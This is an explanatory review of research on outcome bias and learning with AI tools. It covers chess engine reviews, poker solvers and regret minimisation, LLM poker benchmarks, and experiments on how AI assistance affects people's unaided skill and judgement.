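On Lichess, the free site whose accuracy score depends on Stockfish, players see an engine's analysis of a game only if they request it. Riedl and Bogert studied which games players choose to have analysed. The site records whether a game has been analysed but not who requested it, so the researchers used only games against bots, programs that people play for practice. Their sample was 403,010 games, including at most the first 50 from each player.

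Players asked for an analysis after 21% of their wins and 11% of their losses. At those rates, losses made up about 41% of the analysed games, compared with 57% of the games played.

This finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes that engines teach people to judge by process. Stockfish grades a move the same way whoever wins the game, but the result strongly influenced whether the player saw the grade. The forecasters in the Good Judgment Project seem to have done the opposite of the chess players and held post-mortems when a forecast had gone wrong. Both groups chose which decisions to examine based on the result. For the chess players, favouring wins was also a poor way to find mistakes, since they played less accurately in the games they lost.

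Riedl and Bogert first consider the explanation that people avoid feedback that threatens their self-image. Another possibility is that tired or bored players are both more likely to lose and less likely to review the game, in which case the loss would not be why they skipped the review.

To separate the two, they used four factors to predict whether each player would lose: how many of the last five games the player had lost, how quickly those games had followed one another, whether the player was new, and how strong the bot was. They used the part of a loss that these factors couldn't explain as a stand-in for mood and effort. When they included it in their model, the gap reversed, and the odds of a review became about 15% higher after a loss than after a win.

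The reversal is fragile. A second version of the model, which allows stronger players to react differently to a loss, puts the odds of reviewing about 6% lower after a loss for a player of average skill. The standard error of the first estimate is about nine times the estimate, although Riedl and Bogert report the estimate as significant by another method. The correction also assumes that the four circumstances affect reviewing only by making a loss more or less likely. But someone who has lost four games in a row may want to know why, or may be tired of chess, whatever the result of the fifth.

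The safest reading is that people don't review most of the games they lose, though losing itself may not make them avoid the engine. The missed reviews matter more for learning than the reason for them, because a player who skips the analysis out of tiredness misses the same mistakes as one who skips it out of vanity.

Skill made a clearer difference. The odds that a player would review a lost game rose by roughly 23% for each step of about 300 rating points, and this pattern held after the correction.

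### Did the reviews help?

After correcting for self-selection, Riedl and Bogert found that analysing either losses or wins had no effect on the accuracy of later games. Before the correction, each analysed loss went with a gain of 0.05 points in accuracy, on Lichess's scale of 0 to 100, and each analysed win with a drop of 0.05, for an overall effect of zero. They conclude that the people who reviewed their losses were keen players who would have improved anyway, through puzzles or practice.

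That conclusion is limited by how little the players used the analysis. The average player analysed 1.2 of the first 50 games, and the most common number was none. The researchers also couldn't see whether someone who asked for an analysis studied it for half an hour or glanced at the score. The result therefore mostly concerns what happens when a site offers excellent feedback and lets people decide whether and how to use it. It doesn't contradict the findings about Go professionals, who study for a living.

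The same difference probably explains why engines narrowed the skill gap among Go professionals but widened it among Lichess players. The weaker professionals gained more, whereas on Lichess the stronger half improved by 0.037 points per analysed game and the weaker half by 0.021. Riedl and Bogert didn't correct the two Lichess figures for self-selection, so they don't establish what caused the gap to widen.

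Players' openings also became more alike. Lichess made 42 major updates between 2020 and 2023, including 24 to its analysis feature. In the 15 days after an analysis update, the variety of openings on the site fell by 0.14 standard deviations compared with the days before, whereas it rose by 0.19 after other updates. Players who had analysed more games were also more likely to repeat an opening they had used recently. Riedl and Bogert concede that some of this may be progress, because people who learn which openings are good will play the same ones. But players can adopt an opening from an engine without knowing what is good about it, just as the planning tutors' pupils learned to look at the far end first.

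### Help on request

If people choose badly when to get feedback, a program could choose for them. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested this in 2025 with a 12-week online training programme for members of chess clubs. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that 216 players took part, all with at least a year of training and about half aged 18 or younger. They could earn between $10 and $150.

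Everyone played against an engine set to their own level. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the program looked for critical positions and alerted the player that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After the player moved, the program either confirmed the choice or showed the best move and explained why it mattered. Players received this process feedback whether or not they went on to win.

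The researchers randomly gave half of the players one extra feature, a button that revealed the best move at any time. At the end, the players without the button had improved by 64% and those with it by 30%. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a difference remained when the researchers tested the players again weeks later.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis describes how a button for requesting AI help harmed players' learning. Players with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. They did better in training games at first, but the group without the button gradually caught up. The harm came from requesting help on problems that were difficult but within the player's reach. Asking about trivial or hopeless positions made little difference.

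Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made the training less rewarding. So some of the gap in learning may come from less practice rather than from seeing the revealed moves.

Very keen players lost much less from having the button, though they still lost something. Greater skill did not reduce the loss. The players knew that relying on the button would not help them later. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Like Baron and Hershey's students, they failed to act on a principle they accepted. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would like in future, 40% of the group with the button chose "no tips", the most popular answer. Glessmer takes this as a wish to escape temptation, though some may just have disliked being interrupted.

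The trial measures the button's harm much better than the alerts' benefit, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to play without tips. They compared both groups with club members outside the study, who improved less, but people who join a three-month training programme are likely to be keener than those who don't. The alerts also signal when to think hard, and players get no such signal in a tournament.

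Still, the result supports the design of the planning tutors, which intervened at each wrong click and never gave the answer in advance. A program that decides when to give feedback can review a game the player won carelessly as thoroughly as one they lost.

### Better moves or a different standard?

The Go studies give good evidence that people who study with engines make better moves afterwards, and the trial with chess clubs shows that how they study matters a great deal. None of these researchers set out to measure how players rate a decision when only its result changes.

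It would be easy to test whether players have adopted the engine's standard. Suppose a player sets a trap that wins at once if the opponent overlooks a simple reply, but otherwise loses a knight. An engine gives the trap the same low grade either way. A player who has adopted the engine's standard would call it a bad move even after it won, and would prefer a teammate who avoids such traps to one who has just won with one. A player who has learned only which moves are good may avoid such traps but still admire someone who wins with one.

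The games players choose to review give only hints. Reviewing wins could be the ideal habit, since a lucky win hides mistakes that nobody else will point out. But the players who reviewed their wins did not improve, and Riedl and Bogert suspect that many were simply enjoying the game again. The keener and stronger players who reviewed their losses came closer to judging by process, but they were looking for the cause of a bad result.

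### Games without dice

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If they are right, anyone who loses has made at least one mistake, so it makes sense to look for the cause of a loss. Engines are very good at finding these mistakes.

The inference from a bad result to a mistake fails when chance affects the outcome. If the man in the 1988 heart case dies during surgery, there may have been no mistake. A chess player used to tracing every defeat to an error might look for one anyway. So engines could train people thoroughly to find mistakes without ever showing them a sound decision that fails only because of bad luck.

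Go programs express their judgements as chances of winning, and professionals now discuss positions in those terms. A 75% chance of winning in Go differs from a 75% chance of rain because nothing random happens after the move. The figure reflects how hard the rest of the game is to work out, and a player who loses from that position has made a mistake later in the game. Choi and colleagues mean this kind of uncertainty when they report that players improved most in the early part of the game, where uncertainty is highest.

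The lesson that carries over best is that success can follow bad decisions. A chess player can win despite a string of poor moves because the opponent made worse ones, and an engine can point out the winner's mistakes. Players who regularly looked for mistakes in their wins might become more suspicious of lucky successes elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested this, for example by asking players who study with engines and players who don't to judge the heart operation or the holiday-cottage gamble.

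## Has poker software taught players to look past luck?

Poker players, unlike chess players, see good decisions fail through bad luck in almost every session. They call outcome bias "resulting", a term that Annie Duke, a former professional, popularized in her book *Thinking in Bets* (2018). Players also have a financial reason to get rid of the habit. Even a strong player can be behind after 10,000 hands, and one who abandons a winning strategy after a bad month gives up what it would have earned.

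For about a decade, players have been able to study with solvers, programs that compute strategies that are very hard to exploit. A solver gives each option a value that doesn't depend on which card comes next, so studying with one should be a good way to break the habit of judging decisions by their outcomes.

### How a solver learns to bluff

Suppose there is $100 in the pot and one round of betting left. Mara is equally likely to hold the best possible hand or the worst, and Tom holds a middling hand. Mara can bet $50 or check (pass). If she bets, Tom can call by matching the $50, or fold and give up the pot.

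If Mara bets only with her best hand, Tom will learn to fold whenever she bets. If she always bets, half her bets are bluffs, and Tom earns an average of 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $50 = $50 by calling. She needs to bluff with some of her weaker hands, but not all of them.

A solver finds it by playing both sides. Yi and Yi (2025), in *Beyond Game Theory Optimal*, describe the standard method, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which repeats a few steps many times:

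1. Both sides start with some arbitrary strategy, such as acting at random.
2. At each decision, the program works out what every available action would have earned against the other side's current strategy.
3. It adds up, over all the rounds so far, how much better or worse each action would have done than the strategy it was using. This total is the action's *regret*.
4. In the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If calling has a regret of $30 and folding $10, Tom's side calls three times in four.

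While Mara's side bluffs too much, Tom's regret for not calling grows, so he calls more. Her bluffs then lose money and she cuts back, which makes folding better for him. The strategies keep changing in response to each other, but in a two-player game their averages settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Here, Mara should always bet her best hand and bet her worst hand a third of the time. Three in four of her bets are then made with her best hand, and a call earns Tom an average of 0.25 × $150 − 0.75 × $50 = $0, the same as folding. He should call two times in three, which makes her bluffs worth an average of (1/3) × $100 − (2/3) × $50 = $0, the same as checking. Mixing their actions this way protects each player from an opponent who notices a pattern.

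This regret differs from what a player feels after folding a hand that would have won, because the program averages over every hand the opponent might hold, weighted by probability. Some versions learn from one random deal at a time, as people do, but over so many deals that luck cancels out. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, report that their company's solver trained on hundreds of millions of hands.

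### What a grade for one decision leaves out

A training program can use a solver's values to grade a decision by the expected value the player gave up. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) gives the example of an opponent who bets $10 into a $30 pot. A call wins $40 or loses $10, so it breaks even if the player has the best hand 20% of the time. If the true chance is 30%, the call is worth 0.3 × $40 − 0.7 × $10 = $5, and a player who folds gives up $5, whoever turns out to have the winning hand. According to *GTO Wizard Review 2026* (Pitt and Robinson, 2026), a favourable review that carries a discount offer for the product, GTO Wizard's trainer gives instant feedback and can analyse hands a customer has already played.

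Such a grade misses some errors. Against a perfect opponent, Mara's worst hand earns the same whether she bets or checks, so each bluff with it gets a perfect grade. But if she bluffs with it every time, Tom can notice, call every bet and win an average of $50. Provost and colleagues distinguish this *frequency mistake* from an *expected-value mistake*, and their benchmark counts only the second kind. To catch a frequency mistake, a trainer has to look at many decisions together.

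The values also depend on what the user assumes. Players who study with PioSolver, a popular solver, have to enter the hands that they and the opponent might hold. After a losing call, a player can make the call come out as correct by adding a few bluffs to the opponent's range. Kim and Sandholm's warning about choosing values after seeing the results applies to home study too.

### Play after wins and losses

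Players' records show how hard it is to ignore results. Smith, Levere and Kurtzman (2009), in *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, found that experienced players typically changed their style after a big pot, and in particular played less cautiously after a big loss. Eil and Lien (2014), in *Staying ahead and getting even*, also found that players' decisions to carry on depended on how the session was going. They had started from the idea that frequent players might be immune to small gains and losses, since such players calculate expected values all the time.

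Lambrecht (2023), in *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping*, looked at two-player online tournaments from the winter of 2016–17, in which each match starts afresh against a new opponent. He tested whether the most active 1% of players were more likely to stop when ahead or behind. Between 70% and 86% of them, depending on the type of match, showed no clear pattern. Among the rest, the more skilled players tended to stop when ahead and play on when behind.

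Players with this habit of playing on won more matches than others overall, but did worse when they were behind. Lambrecht estimates that their expected profit from a match then fell by 30–50%. A small drop in win rate can have this effect because the profit margin is also small. If the site keeps 4% of the prize money, a player who normally wins 54% of matches makes about 3.7 cents per dollar staked. By Lambrecht's estimate, the win rate drops to about 53.2% when the player is behind, and the profit to 2.2 cents. The drop was no longer significant when he counted matches up to two hours apart as one session, instead of one hour, which may mean that a break of an hour or so is enough to recover.

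Stopping when ahead and playing on when behind also produces many small winning sessions and an occasional very bad one. A player who counted winning sessions would think the habit was working, but Lambrecht found that these players' total profits were no different from other people's.

Knowing the odds doesn't make players follow expected value. *Skewness Preferences*, a working paper on 4.45 million online poker choices between a safe option and a gamble with known odds, found that players strongly preferred *skewness*, meaning a small chance of a large win. The preference was strongest among experienced and unsuccessful players.

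None of these studies measured outcome bias as Baron and Hershey did. Chasing losses doesn't necessarily show outcome bias, because a player may know they played the hands well and just want the money back. The studies also didn't compare people who used solvers with people who didn't, and the earliest appeared before solvers were in common use.

### What professionals say about solvers

Most of the evidence that solvers changed how people think about poker is testimony. In Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*, Liv Boeree, a World Series of Poker champion who retired in 2019, says poker went from a "fuzzy art to a hard science". She says anyone who played for high stakes without solvers would "get eaten alive", and that most players who rejected them fell behind. Professionals memorise the solver's play in common situations and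 draw general lessons from its play in rare ones.

Players also depart from the equilibrium strategy on purpose, because it protects them against any opponent but doesn't take full advantage of a weak one. If someone always throws paper in rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random only breaks even on average, while one who switches to scissors wins every time until the opponent adapts. Igor Kurganov, another former professional, says players make fewer such adjustments against opponents they consider as good as themselves.

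Departing from the solver's strategy can be excellent process if the player has good evidence about the opponent, but it can also lead players back to resulting. Suppose Tom calls four of Mara's bets and two turn out to be bluffs. He might decide that she bluffs too much and start calling every time. But if she is playing the equilibrium strategy, in which one bet in four is a bluff, four calls will expose two or more bluffs about 26% of the time. Tom would then be changing a sound strategy because of luck.

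Boeree's account is good evidence that solver study helps people win, but not that it makes them fairer judges of a hand somebody else lost. If anyone has run a controlled trial of that, it isn't well known. Nobody seems to have compared large numbers of hands from before and after solvers spread either, as Shin and colleagues did with Go. Poker is harder to study this way because records of online games usually leave out the cards of players who folded, and without those cards nobody can tell whether the fold was right.

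Poker players do at least ask in public whether a losing play was a sound decision. A PokerNews analysis by the solver company GTO Wizard examines whether Phil Ivey, a famous professional, wasted his chips in a tournament with a pair of aces or made a play consistent with the solver's strategy. Still, the hand would probably have attracted less scrutiny if the aces had won.

### Frequencies without reasons

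A solver produces a table that lists, for each hand, how often to take each action and what that action is worth. It doesn't explain why two similar hands should be played differently. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the shared cards are an eight, a six and a five, and a player faces a raise. Ten-nine and jack-four both need a seven to make a straight, but the solver folds jack-four and never folds ten-nine.

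The reason is that a seven would give ten-nine the best possible hand, whereas jack-four would make a lower straight that loses to anyone holding a nine. A player who always folded ten-nine would also never have that best hand when a seven came, and opponents could take advantage of that. So the call partly protects the player's other hands, which is hard to see from a frequency.

Wang and colleagues tried to explain a solver's decisions in words. They trained a decision tree on more than 250 million of these decisions and limited it to five quantities at each branch so that a person could read it. To explain a hand, their program finds another hand that the solver plays differently in the same situation, identifies the branch where the two hands separate, and writes the difference as a rule.

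They then had eight LLM set-ups predict the solver's frequencies for hands whose answers they hadn't seen. Without help, the predictions were off by an average of 21 percentage points per action. Extra figures from the solver's output increased the error to 26 points. The error was 17 points with the hand's path through the tree, and 10 with the contrasting hand and its rule. The LLM picked the solver's most frequent action in 76% of cases, up from 57%.

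That fits what Das and Chernova found with chess novices, who benefited from being given reasons but not from seeing moves highlighted. But Wang and colleagues tested their rules on language models, so nobody knows yet whether the rules would help a person. The tree also only approximates the solver, with an average error of about 9 points, so a rule that accurately describes the tree may not be the reason for the solver's choice.

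Ganzfried and Chiswick took a simpler approach and looked for one rule that a player could use at the table. Players already had a formula for how often to call a bet so that the opponent's bluffs don't pay:

minimum defence frequency = pot / (pot + bet)

For Mara's $50 bet into $100 this gives two-thirds, as before. The formula ignores how strong the two players' hands are likely to be, and someone who almost certainly has the worse hand should call less. Ganzfried and Chiswick solved 100,000 simplified games with a ten-card deck for each of three bet sizes, and arrived at

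calling frequency = minimum defence frequency − 0.5 × range advantage + 0.25

with the old formula as an upper limit. *Range advantage* is the chance that the bettor has the better hand, counting a tie as half. If it is 0.7, Tom should call about 57% of the time instead of 67%. The new rule cut the typical error against the solved games from about 9 percentage points to 6. Ganzfried and Chiswick didn't test it on players or in full-scale poker.

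### Can a chatbot explain the hand instead?

Chatbots will readily explain a poker hand, but those of early 2026 played poorly. Provost and colleagues had LLMs play 5,000 hands each against their solver. GPT-5.3, the best of them, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands after adjusting for luck. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against their usual opponents. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136, more than twice as much as a program that folded whenever it could.

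Some of the errors were elementary. GPT-5.3 got the suits of its own cards wrong in about 2% of hands. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four, which gave it three fours, but described its hand as king-queen with nothing. Li, Wang and Huang argue that LLMs know the concepts but can't tell which one should take priority in a particular hand. When they gave GPT-5.5 rules written by expert players, with a program choosing the rules to fit each situation, its losses fell from 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to 5.7.

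A chatbot can give a fluent but wrong account of why a player lost, which is a poor remedy for judging decisions by their outcomes. Newer models may well do better, given how quickly the models' losses shrank between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3. For now, a poker tutor would be safer if it took its values from a solver and used the LLM to put them into words.

### Learning the chart

Li and colleagues note that players spend months memorising which hands to raise, call or fold before the first shared cards appear. Their software reduces that stage to 12 charts and looks up the right one. Memorising the same chart before a game is ordinary study, but consulting such a program during an online game is cheating. Card Player reports that, to detect this, modern platforms compare the times of players' solver queries with the hands they played.

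A memorised chart protects players somewhat against judging decisions by their outcomes. It fixes the standard before anyone sees the cards, so a player who folds a weak hand and then sees the shared cards make it a winner can still say that the fold was right. But the player is trusting the chart, and has no standard for a situation it doesn't cover.

Asking players what their opponent is likely to hold could help distinguish those who have learned the reasoning from those who have memorized a table of plays. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) did this with three small language models in simplified poker and other games. At each decision, it compared the model's stated belief with the correct probabilities, and the model's action with the best response to that belief. The actions fitted the models' own beliefs 39–53% of the time, compared with 36–38% expected by chance.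 The model stated its belief in a separate exchange, so it may have acted on a different one. Still, the method separates a bad estimate from a bad choice, which grading the action alone can't do.

Tom's calls show why the estimate matters. Calling two-thirds of the time is right against an opponent who bluffs as often as the solver would. If Tom has good evidence that Mara never bluffs, he should fold every time, but if he has learned only the two-thirds figure, he will keep calling.

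## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

Chess, Go and poker players have to compete without their programs, so they regularly find out what they can do alone. A doctor or student who uses AI every day might not find out for years. Several research teams have therefore tested how people perform without AI in fields other than games, mostly comparing people who had previously had AI help with people who never had it.

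These tests measure how well people reach a good answer on their own, not the standard they use to judge decisions. The two are connected, though, because someone who can't estimate the odds has little to judge a decision by except its result or the AI's recommendation.

### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had the chatbot model GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so they could ask for an answer and copy it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip problems, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as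 a sign of giving up.

| Unaided test | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 people from the control group and 6 from the AI group, so the AI group may have kept more weak solvers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand with easy fraction problems, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference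 in how often people skipped problems was not.

The control group had done all the practice problems by themselves, and everyone saw the correct solution after a mistake. So the gap may exist because people who copied answers missed out on practice, not because GPT-5 damaged a skill they already had. The test also came immediately after the help ended, so it is unclear whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

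If easy access to answers weakens people's judgement, a penalty for using them might help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people puzzles in which they used logical clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without a button that always correctly revealed one object's position, and then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each press of the button lost them 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. People pressed it 6.7 times on average with the smaller penalty and 3.3 times with the larger one.

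In the final stage, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had been given the cheap button took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 87 for those given the expensive button and 92 for those given none. Between the first stage and the last, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without the button, 1.66 with the expensive one and 1.32 with the cheap one. This order would be expected if easy help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak. The researchers used a one-sided test and a lenient 10% significance threshold even for the difference between the largest and smallest gains.

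Wu and colleagues also looked at what people did while the button was available. Those who spent a larger share of their time working alone before pressing it improved more. After controlling for that share and for initial ability, the researchers found that how often people pressed the button made no difference to their improvement. Because people chose how long to work alone, these findings are correlational.

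### Hints and answers

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues published the best-known trial comparing hints with answers, which took place in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. According to Yao's summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), access to an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades in an exam without AI by 17%. Students who practised with a version that gave hints also got higher practice grades, without the same loss in the exam. Liu and colleagues describe the hints as only a partial remedy, and neither they nor Yao mention any gain in the exam. On this evidence, hints prevent harm but don't necessarily teach students more than ordinary practice does.

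In the chess-club trial, too, players whose program could reveal the best move on request improved less than those without that option. Yao also reports that when Shen and Tamkin had developers learn a new Python library, those with an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Among developers with the assistant, those who asked it for explanations still learned the library, but those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower.

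In the second fractions experiment, people who asked GPT-5 for hints did better on the test than those who mainly asked for answers, but this may not mean that asking for hints protected their skills. Of the people with access to GPT-5, the 61% who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But the 12% who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%. They had practised unaided, as the control group had, so they were probably better at fractions to begin with, which the easy screening problems had not picked up. The people who asked only for hints may have been better at fractions to begin with too.

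*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations themselves. In the main test, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs, with GPT-5.5 as a coach. They then played two similar endgames alone. Another 100 people played all three without help. The researchers gave the coach the best move each time and let it share the move with anyone who asked.

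People who often asked the coach for the next move tended to do better while they had its help (a correlation of 0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse without it (−0.22). People who often explained their own thinking to the coach tended to do better alone (0.36), but this had no relation to how they did with help. People also tended to do better later when the coach described the current position, for instance by listing the legal moves (0.23), and worse when it supplied the next move (−0.24).

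The researchers checked whether the more talkative players had been better from the start. They adjusted for self-rated skill and for the quality of the first move, which everyone made before the coach became available. The link between thinking aloud and playing better remained. People who enjoy working things out may still both explain more and play better, whatever the coach does.

In the experimental part of the study, the researchers rewrote real messages to the coach, kept the position and the rest of the conversation the same, and compared the replies. Turning a message into a request for the next move produced more bare answers, and turning it into a question about the previous move produced more descriptions of the board. So people's wording partly determines which kind of help they get. Whether choosing the better kind would improve their later play is untested.

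The coach made no clear difference to unaided play. The average gain was 0.25 discs out of 64, which could easily be chance. Yet people who had used the coach rated their own success in the unaided games significantly higher than people who had not. Someone who gains confidence without skill in this way won't notice unless their results are measured.

### Novices who learned from the answers

Other experiments found that people were better off after using AI, including one in which the AI gave its answer in every case. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to tell cancerous from harmless growths on lung scans. All the trainees heard a one-hour lecture and attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then classified 30 scans.

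In the second of two randomised studies, one group of 80 had an AI's help on the first 15 scans. The AI outlined the growth, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven measurements, such as volume and location. On the last 15 scans, without the AI, this group was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a group that had worked alone throughout. A third group, which had seen only the outline and the probability, and only during the workshop, was right 82.4% of the time.

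In the first study, trainees who had the AI's full output during the workshop and then worked alone got 71.0% of scans right, compared with 67.8% for those who had no AI. That is about one more correct scan in every 30. So help on real attempts seems to have taught more than watching worked examples did, although the two gains come from separate studies.

The AI's help didn't make the trainees all think alike either. He and colleagues calculated how often three trainees would reach the right diagnosis by majority vote. If each is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are unrelated, the vote is right with probability

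p² × (3 − 2p)

If trainees who are each right 87.7% of the time made independent mistakes, their vote would be right 95.8% of the time. In the group that had used the AI on the first 15 scans, the vote was right 93.2% of the time, so their mistakes overlapped only a little. In the group that had worked alone, the vote was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 87.4% if their mistakes had been independent. The gap was slightly larger in the group that had seen the AI's probabilities during the workshop.

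Ordinary chatbots can also leave people knowing more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about gene editing, carbon capture or blockchain and write an essay. They allowed ChatGPT in a randomly chosen half of the sessions. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed ChatGPT scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher, and about three-quarters of that gain remained a week later. These students also wrote clearer and more relevant essays without help in the second session. Those who had used ChatGPT mainly for explanations kept their gains, while those who had it write for them lost the advantage they had shown in their first essays. As in the fractions study, the students chose how to use ChatGPT.

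Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected that students would learn more if they had to read before they could ask an AI tutor questions. They gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes with an economics textbook. Some had the tutor throughout, some got it after ten minutes, and some never had it. Everyone then took a test without the book or the tutor. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who never had it. Students who had to wait scored only 0.13 higher, which was not statistically significant. They sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, whereas students with the tutor throughout asked gradually as they read.

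### What might make the difference

The difference between hints and answers can't be the whole explanation, since the lung-scan AI always gave its answer. He and colleagues think the important thing is whether the learner still has to work on the problem. A person can copy the answer to a fraction problem without reading the fractions, but a trainee given a 70% estimate still has the scan in front of them and has to decide. The trainees also had a reason to care, because the top 3% won a prize, while the people doing fractions earned the same however many they got right.

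Feedback probably mattered as well. In the fractions experiments, the control group saw the correct solution after every mistake, so GPT-5 had little to add. He and colleagues mention no such corrections during the scan task. If there were none, trainees could learn only from the AI that they had misread a scan, and people who worked alone could repeat the same mistake 30 times.

The tests also measured different things. A student can learn what gene editing is from a good explanation, but becoming quick at fractions takes repetition. Estimating and weighing odds probably takes repetition too, since the debiasing games and planning tutors that worked all made people practise.

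### Months and years

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two at most. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items the chatbot got wrong, so its advice was reliable.

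Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The whole decline came from fake items, which people increasingly took for real ones. But accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, a drop that could be due to chance. So people may have been relying on the chatbot, or tired, right after using it, and mostly recovered between sessions.

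The study had no group without AI, so it is impossible to say how much of the decline the chatbot caused. Participants may have got bored, and 38 of the original 105 are missing from the analysis because they dropped out or failed attention checks. The safest conclusion is that a month of correct, patient explanations did not make people better at spotting fake news. Even so, by the end 18 of the 67 who remained had gone from scepticism to trusting the chatbot, and some said it had taught them to identify false stories.

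Yao describes a three-month randomised experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers produced better drafts with AI. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group, but junior lawyers who had used it did not on average. Compared with the control group, these juniors produced more poor work and more good work. The researchers suspect that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others, which the average doesn't show.

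The most worrying long-run figure comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI detection system. According to Yao, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth.

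These doctors already had the skill, so missed practice can't explain the fall as it might for people who copied answers to fraction problems. If AI caused the fall, the doctors had lost some of their ability, or at least some of their vigilance. But the study was observational and didn't randomly assign doctors or patients to AI. The patients, the workload or the choice of which examinations to do without AI may have changed at the same time. The fall is a serious warning about an important skill, but its cause is much less certain than in the short experiments.

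Yao's own study covers the longest period, 2018 to 2025, and 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. The site doesn't record who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed more of these signs improved more slowly. Each standard deviation increase in the signs was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. For users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. Among users who started in the AI era and reached a major university contest, a larger shift towards the AI-like pattern was associated with somewhat better team scores.

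Yao concludes that the contests admit people who use AI to practise and screen out those who use it to avoid practising. That fits the findings on hints and answers, but skilled programmers can also solve a problem at the first attempt, so the traces are uncertain evidence. Some long-run evidence is encouraging. Yao cites a study in which call-centre workers who lost their AI assistant during outages still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it.

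### Cognitive surrender

People can also stop using their judgement while they still have the AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Deferring to a reliable system can be sensible, so they secretly made their AI unreliable.

The researchers used seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Such a question might ask how much a pen costs if a notebook and the pen cost $2.20 together and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people answer 20 cents, but the right answer is 10 cents. In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot on each question and 121 worked alone. For each question, the chatbot randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

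People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. They followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one.

The 79.8% figure overstates the effect. It counts only the questions on which people opened the chat, so they consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions where it was wrong (0.528 × 0.798). Some would have made the same mistake anyway, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people are drawn to, and those working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm the chatbot caused.

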